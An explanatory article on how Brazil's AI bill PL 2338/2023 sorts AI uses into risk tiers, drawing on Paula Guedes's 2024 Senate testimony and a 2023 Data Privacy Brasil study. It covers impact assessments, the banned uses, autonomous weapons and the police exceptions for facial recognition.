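# Paula Guedes on how Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) classifies risk

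## Paula Guedes, the bill and its risk tiers

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"). It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people. It would ban the most dangerous uses, attach heavy duties to a second group, and apply light rules to the rest. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

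Paula Guedes is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who has analysed this scheme as both a scholar and an advocate. In 2023 Guedes was a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, a non-profit that works on data protection, and a doctoral student in law and artificial intelligence at the Portuguese Catholic University in Porto. Guedes also has a master's degree in international and European law from the same university.

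### Whose views are whose

The main source for Guedes's own views is a speech of about ten minutes to a Senate committee on 2 July 2024, officially transcribed in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Guedes spoke for the AI working group of Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Coalition), a group of more than 50 Brazilian digital-rights organisations. The arguments in the speech are Guedes's, but Guedes said that some of the positions were also the Coalition's, such as the working group's support for the draft then before the committee. Guedes's signed articles and quoted remarks also count as Guedes's own views, but the Coalition's unsigned papers do not, even where they agree with the speech.

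In the longer analysis, *Key Themes in AI Regulation* (2023, "the 2023 study" from here on), Bioni, Garrote and Guedes compared the bill with laws, proposals and guidelines from other countries and international bodies. Data Privacy Brasil, which Bruno Bioni founded and directs, published it. Marina Garrote, also a lawyer, contributed in May and June 2023, especially to the chapter on risk-based regulation. That chapter is the closest to the subject of the tiers, so its arguments belong to all three authors.

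### The bill and its three tiers

The bill grew out of a draft by a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it in May 2023. A temporary committee on AI then took it over. Its rapporteur, the member who redrafts a bill and recommends how to vote on it, was Senator Eduardo Gomes. Rodrigo Badaró, who spoke for the Brazilian bar association at the July 2024 hearing, counted more than 26 public hearings and over 120 speakers in the process.

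The top tier, excessive risk, is a list of purposes for which nobody may develop, deploy or use an AI system. Gomes's redraft of 18 June 2024 added autonomous weapons to the list, which Guedes welcomed. The second tier, high risk, covers uses that are allowed but carry extra duties for "AI agents", the bill's term for the people and companies that develop, distribute or deploy AI systems. Systems on neither list fall into a residual tier, where some general governance duties still apply. A preliminary assessment before release determines which tier a system belongs to.

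Bioni and colleagues compare the arrangement to a pyramid, with many lightly regulated uses at the base and a few banned ones at the tip. They say a ban makes sense where a use brings more risk than benefit. They add that naming the tiers is not enough, and that a law also needs criteria for placing a system in a tier, such as the context of use, the degree of automation, how explainable the output is, and the possible effect on people. Without such criteria, a company cannot tell in advance what obligations it has.

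The numbering of the articles has changed along the way:

| Version | Excessive risk | High risk | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill (May 2023) | Arts. 14–16 | Arts. 17–18 | Introduced in the Senate |
| June 2024 text (18 June 2024) | Art. 13 | Art. 14 | Rapporteur's redraft, the version Guedes's testimony analyses |
| Senate text (10 December 2024) | Art. 13 | Art. 14 | Passed by the Senate |
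| Chamber of Deputies (to early December 2026) | No adopted text | No adopted text | Under discussion |

Readers comparing commentary from different years can therefore misread references to Article 14, which opens the section on banned uses in the 2023 bill but lists the high-risk uses in the two later texts. No version lists uses for the residual tier.

Progress in the Chamber has been slow. On 9 June 2026, its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Those talks matter because the bill returns to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)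 reported that Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections.

The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) describes it as still in the Chamber on 5 November, and no news of a vote had appeared by early December. The Senate text is so far the latest version that either house is known to have adopted, and the deputies can still change the risk tiers.

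### Asymmetric risk-based regulation

The 2023 study calls the method behind the tiers asymmetric risk-based regulation. The reasoning is that the same technology is used in sectors that have little in common, so a single set of duties would be too heavy in some and too weak in others. Instead, the risk of each use is assessed in its context, and the result determines the weight of the obligations, rights and responsibilities that go with it. Duties can differ between two systems in the same hospital, or between the company that builds a system and the one that deploys it. Regulators can also use the risk ranking to decide where to spend their time.

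Bioni and colleagues found versions of this approach in the European Union, Canada and the United States and in the work of the OECD and UNESCO. They think it is good for innovation because the state intervenes in proportion to the risk. Guedes repeated the point in the testimony a year later. The argument is sound as a matter of design, but whether the burden is proportionate in practice depends on how many uses fall into the upper tiers and how much the duties there cost.

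The term "risk-based" also leaves open who manages the risk. The study describes models ranging from command and control, where the state sets the rules and manages the risk itself, to self-regulation, where companies do. Most AI proposals fall in between, under what the study calls co-regulation, where the state commits resources and gives companies incentives to share the work.

Even the mixed models differ in how much say they give the public, which is the difference the authors care about most. Their preferred precedent is Brazilian environmental law, which lets members of the public speak at hearings on environmental impact studies and gives civil society seats on councils, some of which can make rules. They warn that without such participation, risk regulation can become a technical exercise among experts and companies. They see the 2023 bill as an incomplete move towards democratic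 oversight of risk and recommend a fuller chapter on public participation.

A risk calculation can accept a small chance of harm in exchange for a large benefit, but a right is supposed to protect a person even when the benefit outweighs the harm. The study calls reconciling the two "difficult" and sees two signs that the bill attempts it. The first is that the bill sets out the rights of people affected by AI and the matching duties, with some of those rights applying regardless of risk tier. The second is its choice of which uses to ban. When a legislature bans a use outright, it decides that the rights at stake cannot be traded for other benefits.

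The paper presents the tiers as one possible indicator of this reconciliation. That claim is suitably modest, and it rests on the bill's structure. A right that holds at every tier still needs someone to enforce it, and a regulator who prioritizes by risk will look least often at the residual tier.

The study also found that the 2023 bill did not expressly cover collective interests such as work and the environment. Generative AI was a harder problem because the tiers depend on knowing how a system will be used, and a model that writes text or makes images has many uses, some of which its developer cannot foresee. Some of these gaps had been addressed by June 2024. In the testimony, Guedes praised new sections on protecting workers and on sustainability, as well as specific duties for general-purpose and generative systems. Those duties apply according to the type of system, so they supplement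 the tiers where sorting by use works worst.

### Self-regulation, innovation and cost

Arguing for the bill, Guedes told the senators that general principles and private codes of conduct are no longer enough to prevent or reduce the harm that AI already does. Guedes's examples included discrimination, the exclusion of marginalised groups from essential services, disinformation, surveillance, the manipulation of children online and the loss of indigenous and local languages.

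This part of the speech was a list, without cases or figures. Another witness, Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, a watchdog that belongs to the Coalition, gave some related figures from a 2020 survey of AI tools in Brazilian public bodies, most of them federal. For 56% of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias, and 47% had no measure of whether they worked. The survey is old and covers government rather than business, but it is evidence of how little checking went on when no AI law required any.

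Marcos Ferrari, the head of the telecoms employers' association Conexis, defended self-regulation at the same hearing. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Ferrari said that an industry code takes about four months to prepare, while some agency rules take more than two years. The sector already had codes on customer service, offers and billing. But telecoms companies have a public regulator, so their record is weak evidence of what firms would do without one. Ferrari also wanted AI rules to be risk-based, but he disagreed with Guedes about how much detail Congress should write into the law and how much it should leave to general principles and industry codes.

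Guedes's second argument is that protecting rights does not block innovation. The 2023 study described the choice as one between innovation that strengthens the democratic rule of law and innovation that weakens it. In the testimony, Guedes cited Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 as a precedent. Opponents of the Code had also predicted that it would hold the country back. Guedes said that consumers are now far better protected and no longer face so many defective products that explode, and that the Code did not make Brazil backward.

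The comparison works against the claim that strong protection must stop development, but it is weaker as a forecast. Guedes offered no estimate of what the Code cost or of how Brazilian industry would have fared without it, and an exploding appliance is easier to regulate than software that changes every week. On the other side of the argument, Jean Paul Neumann, speaking for Assespro, a federation of IT companies with about 3,000 members, listed the Code, the Civil Code and the data protection law among the laws that already reduce the risks of AI. If he is right, a new statute adds less protection than Guedes supposes, and its cost is harder to justify.

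According to Guedes, the European Commission's impact study for the EU's AI Act estimated that most systems would fall outside the high-risk tier. For high-risk systems, the extra regulatory cost would be close to zero in sectors that already have similar obligations and 5% to 10% elsewhere. Guedes did not say what the percentage was a share of, and the estimate concerns European companies under a European law. Neumann predicted that governance could cost far more than the AI project itself, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. Neumann gave no calculation for this. Nobody at the hearing offered a measurement of what the bill would cost a Brazilian firm.

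Guedes also said that people who insist regulation conflicts with innovation certainly have an interest in keeping things as they are, which is unfair to at least one critic. Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, called the June 2024 text a great improvement before turning to its practical problems. One article would have required developers to provide a guarantee of up to ten years, but some systems get a new version every day, so it was unclear which version the guarantee would cover. Meira also expected effective human oversight to be expensive, and pointed out that an explanation that satisfies one user may mean nothing to another. Complying with all this could cost more than running the system. The tiers address part of this concern by sparing low-risk systems the heaviest duties, but they are less helpful to a small company that constantly updates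 a high-risk product.

Badaró thought the economic argument favored regulation. Billions of dollars were going into AI abroad and almost nothing into AI in Brazil, even though Brazil had no AI law to deter investors. Clear rules might attract investment, and they would keep states, cities and sector regulators from each writing their own.

Guedes pointed to a section of the bill with incentives for small companies, and said that anyone who thought the bill would stop start-ups had surely not read it. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo who had sat on the commission of jurists, was disappointed with the bill. An earlier Senate draft contained eleven measures to promote innovation, but the June 2024 text kept three, mostly regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and support for small and medium-sized firms. Without asking for lighter duties,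 Maranhão argued that Brazil would need public money, good data and partnerships with industry to build its own large models, and that the bill now provided for less of all this than before.

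## How a system is assessed: the preliminary check and the impact assessment

The company itself first sorts its system into a risk tier through a preliminary assessment. If the result is high risk, the company must also carry out a longer study, the algorithmic impact assessment. The 2023 bill required both steps, but the Senate later made the preliminary assessment optional.

### The preliminary assessment

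Lemos, Buarque and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in the jurists' draft behind the bill in *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais*, written for LAPIN, a research centre on internet policy in Brasília. Under article 13, the supplier of every AI system had to assess it before putting it on the market or into service. The supplier's main task was to compare the system's intended purposes with the lists in the articles on excessive and high risk, which set the criteria for the assessment. Suppliers of general-purpose systems had to state the uses they had in mind. Bioni and colleagues add that the supplier had to document the result so that an authority could hold it to account later.

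The June 2024 text moved the assessment to article 12. Patricia Peck, a lawyer on Brazil's National Cybersecurity Committee, told senators that either the developer or the company using the system could carry it out, according to the Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

The preliminary assessment determines whether a system is banned, needs an impact assessment or carries only the general duties. Under the jurists' draft, the authority could change a company's classification of its system after notifying the company, and could order an impact assessment to help with its investigation. If it reclassified the system as high risk, the impact assessment and the extra governance measures became compulsory. A company also risked a penalty if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. Bioni and colleagues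 value the authority's power to reclassify systems because it means companies alone don't decide the classification. They contrast this with the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, which left the prior assessment implicit and gave authorities no mechanism for monitoring it.

For example, a developer might build a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for a chain of shops. Before selling it, the developer writes down its purpose and checks the two lists. Ranking job applicants is not a banned purpose, so the developer only has to decide whether the program is high risk, and concludes that it is not because a recruiter makes the final choice. The authority later finds that recruiters open only the top twenty CVs, so the program in effect rejects everyone else. The authority reclassifies the program as high risk, and the developer now owes an impact assessment for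 a product already in use.

### The charge of prior censorship

The Senate committee held a hearing on risk classification on 1 July 2024, the day before Guedes spoke. Most of the speakers came from business. Marcelo Almeida of ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, said the bill's preliminary assessment was "in truth" censorship, but he did not explain the comparison.

Mateus Costa-Ribeiro founded Talisman IA, a start-up whose software reads documents. He used the phrase "prior censorship" to describe the requirement that developers build and design high-risk models in a particular way, with a fine that he put at R$50 million or 2% of revenue. He had a separate objection to the preliminary assessment, which was that it applied to every system, whatever its risk. He said even the developer of a model that tells cats from dogs would have to carry one out, and he called this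 humiliating for Brazilian developers.

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Guedes replied the next day that the censorship argument did not hold up. The assessment only measures a system's degree of risk to determine which obligations apply, and does not by itself prevent anyone from developing or using AI. Guedes added that people who are so afraid of governance duties must know that they are developing technology irresponsibly. That remark does not address Costa-Ribeiro's example, which was a harmless model.

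For most systems, the company assesses its own product and needs no permit to release it, so the process differs from censorship, in which an official decides in advance what may appear. In the European Commission study that Guedes cited, only 5% to 15% of systems were in the high-risk tier. If Brazil's figures are similar, most companies would only have to keep the assessment on file and meet the general duties.

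The reply is incomplete for the top tier, because a company that reaches an "excessive" result has to stop. The ban itself comes from the article that lists the forbidden uses, and it would apply even if nobody had assessed the system. Guedes's "by itself" leaves room for this. But somebody has to decide whether a particular product falls under that article, and in a borderline case the company first does so in the preliminary assessment. In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, the slides for the 1 July hearing, Patricia Peck described the stakes more accurately than either side when she said that classification determines whether a company can use the technology at all, as well as which duties come with it.

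The two camps were also closer than the word "censorship" suggests. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, told Costa-Ribeiro that he agreed with him completely. He then described the system he would prefer, in which developers classify their own products, must be able to justify the result, and may be audited afterwards. Article 12 already provided for something very similar. Pontes's actual objections were to fixed lists of risky uses and to criteria he found too subjective.

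### From duty to option

Five months later, the Senate removed the duty. Under article 12 of the Senate text, an AI agent "may" carry out a preliminary assessment before release. Doing so counts as good practice and can bring the company benefits, including priority in later conformity assessments. Sector regulators can also decide when a company needs only a simplified assessment or none at all.

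This answers Costa-Ribeiro's objection about cats and dogs, but it also removes a feature that Bioni and colleagues saw as a strength of the bill. A company with a plainly harmless product loses little by skipping the check, but a company with a product that might be high-risk also has a reason to skip it, since a written finding of high risk would be awkward to ignore.

In the jurists' draft, a high-risk result in the preliminary assessment triggered the impact assessment. Once the preliminary assessment is optional, the requirement for an impact assessment has to depend on what the system is actually used for. Otherwise, a company could avoid the impact assessment by skipping the preliminary one.

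Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, an unsigned paper written for the deputies in 2025, contains a redraft that would again require every AI agent to carry out the preliminary assessment. Regulators could exempt some firms, such as micro-enterprises, small companies and start-ups, or let them do a simpler version. This relief would cover only the preliminary assessment, so small firms with high-risk products would still have to meet the full requirements. The Coalition fears that large groups would otherwise leave risky development to small companies and buy them afterwards.

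The Coalition says a compulsory check would not affect innovation in any way, since the bill exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. That claim is too strong, because companies would still bear the cost of the check at launch, and some software companies launch something every week.

The redraft makes the assessment compulsory in the opening sentence but keeps the Senate's next paragraph, which calls it good practice and offers benefits for doing it. A company could cite that paragraph as a sign that the assessment is still voluntary, although a legislator might reasonably reward companies for doing a required assessment well.

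### The algorithmic impact assessment

The second step, the impact assessment, is much more demanding. The 2023 bill required it for high-risk systems, and the first version of the assessment had to be ready before the system's release. Lemos and colleagues explain that it had to be done by a professional or team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge who could work independently. The authority could specify when these assessors had to come from outside the company.

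The assessment had four stages: preparing, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. The left column below lists what the assessment had to record, and the right column applies each item to the CV-screening program.

| Required content | CV-screening example |
|---|---|
| Known and reasonably foreseeable risks | The program may repeat the preferences of past recruiters |
| Benefits | Shops can handle more applications |
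| Likelihood of harm and number of people affected | How often good applicants rank low, and how many people apply |
| Severity of harm and effort needed to mitigate it | A lost job, which is hard to restore once someone else has it |
| How the system works | Which parts of a CV raise or lower the score |
| Tests and mitigation, especially for discrimination | Results compared by sex, race and age |
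| Training and awareness of risks | Recruiters learn not to rely on the ranking alone |
| Mitigation measures and the risk that remains, with regular quality tests | Random checks of rejected CVs, and the errors that still get through |
| Public information about the remaining risk | A notice to applicants |

Where harm might be irreversible or hard to reverse, the assessors also had to consider early, incomplete or speculative evidence. This follows the precautionary principle, which holds that a risk should not be ignored just because it is uncertain.

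International bodies differ on how an assessment should treat benefits. Bioni and colleagues report that an AI committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, wanted assessors to look for possible rights violations and leave weighing them against benefits until someone decides whether to use the system. UNESCO's recommendation includes benefits in the assessment. Recording them does no harm as long as assessors keep them separate from possible violations, so that faster hiring, for example, does not make a discriminatory test result look less serious.

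The authors want the law to set minimum steps for the assessment, as "a floor and not a ceiling". They cite an earlier Brazilian bill, PL 21/20, as a warning because it defined an AI impact report but gave few details of the report's aims, deadlines or contents. The issue is still being debated. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes, among other things, setting out the impact-assessment procedure in the law and removing sector regulators' power to make rules about it. Guedes is not on the team listed in that document.

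The 2023 bill described the impact assessment as a continuous process, with periodic updates throughout the system's life, and let the authority decide how often these were due. By contrast, a Californian bill called for annual updates, and Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production.

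### Publication, participation and collective rights

Bioni and colleagues demand that the public be able to see the results of impact assessments, that affected people be able to take part, and that assessors consider social and collective rights as well as individual ones.

The 2023 bill's publication rules were fairly good. The conclusions of an impact assessment had to be public, subject to trade secrets. They had to include at least the system's purpose and context of use, the measures taken against risk, the remaining risk, and a description of any participation by affected groups. Public bodies also had to publish their preliminary assessments, whatever the system's risk tier. A public database could hold both kinds of document, partly to help people find out which systems affect them and to help companies learn from each other.

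These rules vary widely among proposals abroad. A bill in Washington State would have required public agencies to submit a report on each automated decision system, with at least 30 days for public comment before approval. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 required companies to send a summary to the regulator, but not to publish the assessment itself. The European Parliament's draft required only public authorities and certain very large platforms to publish a summary. The Brazilian rule was broader than the European one because it covered every high-risk system.

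Even so, a rejected applicant might not learn much from the published conclusions, because their minimum content does not include the results of discrimination tests. A company could report that it had reduced bias in its CV program without giving the figures needed to check the claim.

The 2023 bill was weaker on participation. The authors argue that affected people can point out harms that a company's own staff would miss, and that they need to see preliminary documents in time to influence the result. The bill referred to "different social segments affected" and "interested parties" without defining either. It required consultation only when a company updated an assessment, though the authority could add requirements for the initial assessment. Job applicants might therefore have no say until a hiring program had ranked thousands of them. The European Parliament's draft gave representatives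 of affected groups six weeks to contribute, but it exempted small and medium-sized companies.

The third demand concerns harm that is hard to see in any single case. An assessor might find that a CV-screening program treats each applicant to one chain of shops acceptably. But if every chain buys the same program, the people it ranks low could be shut out of a whole line of work. The study calls the bill "still timid" on this point and prefers UNESCO's broader approach. Guedes later praised the sections on workers and sustainability in the June 2024 text, but they do not settle the matter. Guedes described them as policy rules for public authorities, which is different from requiring companies to examine these effects in their own assessments.

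The study is still favourable overall, finding the Brazilian proposal the only one compatible with all the others because it sets out criteria, a method and a time for the analysis, and rules for review. But the study compares only written procedures, including foreign drafts that later changed, and no company had yet carried out an assessment under the Brazilian bill. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the bill's assessments would prevent more harm.

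### Systems that change and tiers that change

Wagner Meira Júnior objects that the procedure assumes a more stable product than most AI companies have. He told the senators that covering all of a system's risks would be challenging even if the system never changed. Because AI systems and their users change constantly, he said, a continuous impact assessment could be costly, difficult and variable. He added that many Brazilian products run on foreign platforms such as ChatGPT, and he could not tell how the bill would deal with this. If the CV program depends on a foreign language model, an update to that model could change the rankings without the developer changing anything.

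The 2023 bill did not require a new assessment for every new version of a system, which weakens the objection. The authority was to decide how often assessments should be updated, taking account of the system's life cycle and field of use. It could borrow from the EU's data protection regulation, which calls for a review when the risk changes, or from the Canadian rules, which add a review when a system's function or scope changes. The CV program would then need a review if it got a new ranking model, but not if only its layout changed. Bioni and colleagues also suggest simpler consultation when the changes since the last assessment are small.

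This would help less with a system whose important parts change every week. How much this would cost is unknown. Meira gave no figure, and Costa-Ribeiro claimed, without giving a source, that engineers would have to spend at least 30% of their time explaining their work.

Peck objected that the authority might reclassify an AI product after a company had made a medium- or long-term investment in it. The company would then face more controls and higher costs at best, and would lose its investment if the product moved into the banned tier. Peck acknowledged that the June 2024 text gave companies a right to defend themselves in the process, but thought the uncertainty would remain.

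Some of that uncertainty follows from letting companies classify their own systems. If the authority had to accept the first result, a developer could secure light duties for years with one generous assessment. Bioni and colleagues also see reclassification as a way for regulators to learn, since some risks only appear once people use a system.

Clearer criteria would reduce the problem. Speaking for the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo at the 1 July hearing, Ana Bialer noted that a company could ask the authority to take its system out of the high-risk tier, but that the June 2024 text did not say on what grounds. The European law gives such grounds, for example that a system only does preparatory work. Under a rule like that, a program that only puts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would be much less likely to.

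The Coalition notes that the Senate text allows for transition periods when regulators add new uses to the high-risk list. A similar period for individual products would also help by giving companies time to adapt, which would answer part of Peck's concern. It would make little sense for a product that turns out to be banned, so in those cases companies depend on how clearly Congress words the ban.

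## Which uses should be banned

Article 13 of the Senate text, on excessive risk, bans the development, deployment and use of AI:

- to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights;
- to exploit people's vulnerabilities with the aim or effect of inducing such behaviour;
- to assess, from personality, characteristics or past behaviour, the risk that a person or group will commit an offence;
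- to enable or facilitate the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
- to give people a universal score, based on social behaviour or personality, that affects their access to goods, services and public policies, where a public authority does this illegitimately or disproportionately;
- in autonomous weapons;
- for real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public (recognising people at a distance as they pass, for example by facial recognition on street cameras), with four exceptions.

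The article gives no general test for which uses to ban. For both Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the 2023 study for Data Privacy Brasil, the test is whether the harm to fundamental rights outweighs any benefit. The study also supports bans on the grounds that some rights are non-negotiable and that some serious risks are impossible to calculate in advance, so a company cannot do a proper impact assessment.

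If a ban rests on weighing harm against benefit, a better product might one day justify an exemption, but no improvement would justify one if the ban rests on a non-negotiable right. According to the Coalition, regulators may add uses to the list but not remove any, so only Congress could lift a ban.

The study's main example of an intolerable use is social scoring. In 2013 the Chinese city of Rongcheng gave each resident 1,000 points, took away 50 for spreading malicious information online and added 40 for winning a national sports or cultural competition. Schemes like this never grew beyond individual cities, and Rongcheng later let residents opt out. The Brazilian ban covers only public authorities and leaves them room to argue that a particular score is legitimate and proportionate.

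The study also compares the 2023 bill with a Chilean bill and two drafts of the EU's AI Act, one from the European Parliament and one from the Council, which represents the member states. The table adds the Senate text.

| Use | 2023 bill | Senate text | EU Parliament draft | EU Council draft | Chilean bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
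| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for public authorities | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone | Banned for public authorities |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Exceptions for police | Exceptions for police | Banned | Exceptions for police | Exceptions for police |
| Crime prediction by profiling | Not banned | Banned | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
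| Emotion recognition | Not banned | Not banned | Banned in policing, border control, work and education | Not banned | Not banned |
| Autonomous weapons | Not banned | Banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |

The final EU law of 2024 followed the Council in allowing exceptions for police. It kept narrower versions of the Parliament's bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction.

### Autonomous weapons

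The ban on autonomous weapons that Guedes welcomed in the June 2024 text was total, whereas an earlier draft had contained exceptions (Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). Pablo Nunes, who coordinates Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition in Brazil, had already praised the Senate at that session for removing the exceptions. He said that guns turn petty arguments into killings in Brazil and help armed groups control territory. He thought autonomous weapons would make this worse and benefit only certain companies.

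The Senate kept the full ban in the text it passed, and the Chamber has not adopted any text that would change it. Guedes did not give reasons for the ban in the speech, but Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) did in a technical note for the Coalition. They argue that lethal autonomous systems put the most important right at risk, leave humans almost no part in the decision, and make it impossible to hold their operators fully responsible. Armed forces are the most likely buyers of such weapons, so the ban's effect also depends on article 1, which sets out what the law does not cover.

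### Facial recognition in policing

Guedes was much less happy with the rule on real-time biometric identification, and asked the senators to remove its exceptions for public security and criminal justice. The Senate kept all four:

- a criminal investigation or trial, if a judge has given reasoned authorisation in advance, there are reasonable signs that the suspect took part, no other means of proof is available, and the offence is not a minor one;
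- a search for crime victims or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- a person caught in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if a judge hears of it immediately;
- the recapture of escaped defendants, and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders that restrict a person's freedom.

In all four cases, the use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible official must review the system's result.

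The exception for warrants is probably the widest because it sets no minimum for the seriousness of the offence. It was not in the 2023 bill, which allowed police to use these systems only for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, for victims and missing people, and for people caught in the act. Police would also have needed a judge's authorisation, and Congress would first have had to pass a separate law. Bioni and colleagues called this a moratorium, meaning a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met. Their study set out the arguments for a moratorium and for a full ban without choosing between them, so Guedes went further in her testimony than in the joint study.

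Guedes argues that facial recognition reinforces discrimination against Black people and people from poor outlying districts, has not worked well, and wastes public money on an unproven technical fix. Guedes also argues that a law that aims to fight discrimination cannot permit a tool that perpetuates it. Guedes gave no figures for these claims, but Nunes had presented some to the Senate three weeks earlier.

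**Discrimination.** Panóptico had recorded at least 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil involving facial recognition, most of them of Black people. In one case, a system wrongly identified a football supporter in Sergipe state as a criminal, and the governor suspended the technology there. The cases are serious, but the count does not show how often the systems fail, because it does not include the number of people scanned or correctly identified.

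It is also weak evidence of a racial gap. Azevedo and colleagues cite official figures for 2021 in which 47% of Brazilians described themselves as brown and 9.1% as black. Brazilian statistics usually count both groups as Black. If Nunes did the same, most of those wrongly detained would probably be Black even if errors were equally common across racial groups.

The Coalition's paper cites two reports from CESeC, a research centre in Rio de Janeiro, but quotes no numbers from either. The 2024 report maps transparency and accountability in facial recognition projects. The 2025 report, with Nunes as lead author, is a national survey of police use.

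Foreign tests offer better evidence of unequal error rates. Nunes cited American research in which three programs made more mistakes with Black women than with white men, with a gap of more than 30%. This appears to be the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ classified people's gender, a different task from finding a wanted person in a crowd. Nunes also said that NIST, the US standards institute, had found higher error rates for some groups even as overall accuracy improved, which is more relevant here.

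Some of the best support for Guedes's first premise came from Senator Marcos Pontes, who was arguing for a more flexible law. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he said that cameras have more trouble with Black faces in some lighting and that police databases contain more Black people. The system therefore searches for more Black people and is more likely to misidentify them. Better software could fix these errors, but even a perfectly accurate system would reproduce the bias in the list of people it searches for.

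A system can perform poorly by identifying the wrong people or by failing to reduce crime. Azevedo and colleagues cite a 2018 article on tests by Welsh police at more than a dozen public events. In one test, more than nine in ten of the almost 2,500 alerts pointed to innocent people. The technology has improved since, but some of the problem comes from searching for a few people in a large crowd. If 20 of the 100,000 people in a stadium are wanted, a system that finds 18 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 118 alerts, of which about 100 would be wrong.

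Officials are supposed to catch these errors in a required review before anyone is detained. How well the review would work depends on what the official can check and how quickly. An officer who has just received an alert may stop the person first and check afterwards.

Nunes said that crime had not improved significantly in states with facial recognition, and that robbery and theft rose in Copacabana while police used it there in 2019. He gave no figures for a comparable area without cameras, so crime might have risen even more without them. He also said that, in the limited data available, most arrests made with the technology were for unpaid child support or small amounts of drugs. The exception for warrants would allow many of these arrests to continue.

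Nunes pointed to towns in Bahia that received cameras even though fewer than 5% of their households had adequate sanitation. This is a good reason to question a town's priorities, but he didn't say how much the cameras cost, and cancelling them might not free up money for sewers. His argument also depends on the previous premise, because cameras might be worth paying for if they prevented a lot of violent crime.

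The fourth premise, the legal principle, is too strong by itself. Guedes told the senators that research had shown that credit scoring can discriminate, yet asked them to treat it as high-risk rather than ban it. So Guedes accepts that a law against discrimination can permit a tool that may discriminate, if there are strong safeguards. Banning facial recognition therefore needs a further reason, and the Coalition gives one: a false match can deprive an innocent person of freedom of movement and the presumption of innocence. Together with the doubts about the technology's benefits, that risk is a reasonable case for treating facial recognition more strictly than credit scoring.

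Azevedo and colleagues argue that people may be afraid to join a protest if they know that cameras can identify them anywhere. This fear does not depend on the cameras making errors, and more accurate cameras would make it worse.

### The case for the exceptions

The exceptions have clear appeal when a child is missing, since a few hours can matter and the family would want police to use every camera they have. When police are looking for someone wanted on a warrant, a judge has already approved the arrest, so the camera only helps carry it out. The EU Council argued similarly in its draft that the public interest outweighs the risk in a closed list of situations. Chile's bill required a court order in each case and allowed only two police forces to use the technology.

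Pontes agreed that facial recognition could count as high-risk today, and said it would be very bad to use it as the only basis for incriminating someone. But the technology is improving, and he thought it might become medium or low risk in the near future, so he argued that the law should let regulators change its classification quickly. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban that only Congress can lift, but a lower error rate would not resolve the concerns about biased police lists or constant surveillance.

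Neither Pontes nor Nunes said how many dangerous fugitives or missing people the cameras had found. Supporters of the exceptions need that number most, since it would show what would be lost under a full ban.

Allowing only a few purposes is also difficult in practice. A camera searching for a missing child has to compare every face that passes, so a city that installs cameras for one exception has built a system that can scan everyone.

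Some deputies want to allow more facial recognition than the exceptions do. A separate bill, PL 1828/23, would allow facial recognition cameras in stations, trains, streets and public buildings, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*. The bill would forbid mass surveillance and require human intervention. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and an auditable record. The bill was on the agenda for the week of 14 July 2026. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, PL 1828/23 would generally allow the facial recognition that PL 2338/2023 generally forbids.

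### The Coalition's redraft of the ban

The Coalition argues that the exceptions legalise much of what police already do. It also says they leave these uses in a legal "limbo", because the Senate did not specify their risk tier or governance duties. That is mostly right, although the requirements of necessity, judicial control and human review still apply. The article does not specify whether a police force must carry out an impact assessment.

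Coalizão Direitos na Rede would remove the four exceptions and ban real-time biometric identification in public places "for public security". The Senate text bans the practice for everyone, then makes exceptions for police and courts. Read literally, the Coalition's version bans it only for public security, so a shopping centre could identify its customers as they walk in. A prosecutor could also argue that a criminal investigation is a matter of criminal justice rather than public security, and so falls outside the ban. In the testimony, Guedes asks to keep the general ban and delete the exceptions, which avoids both problems.

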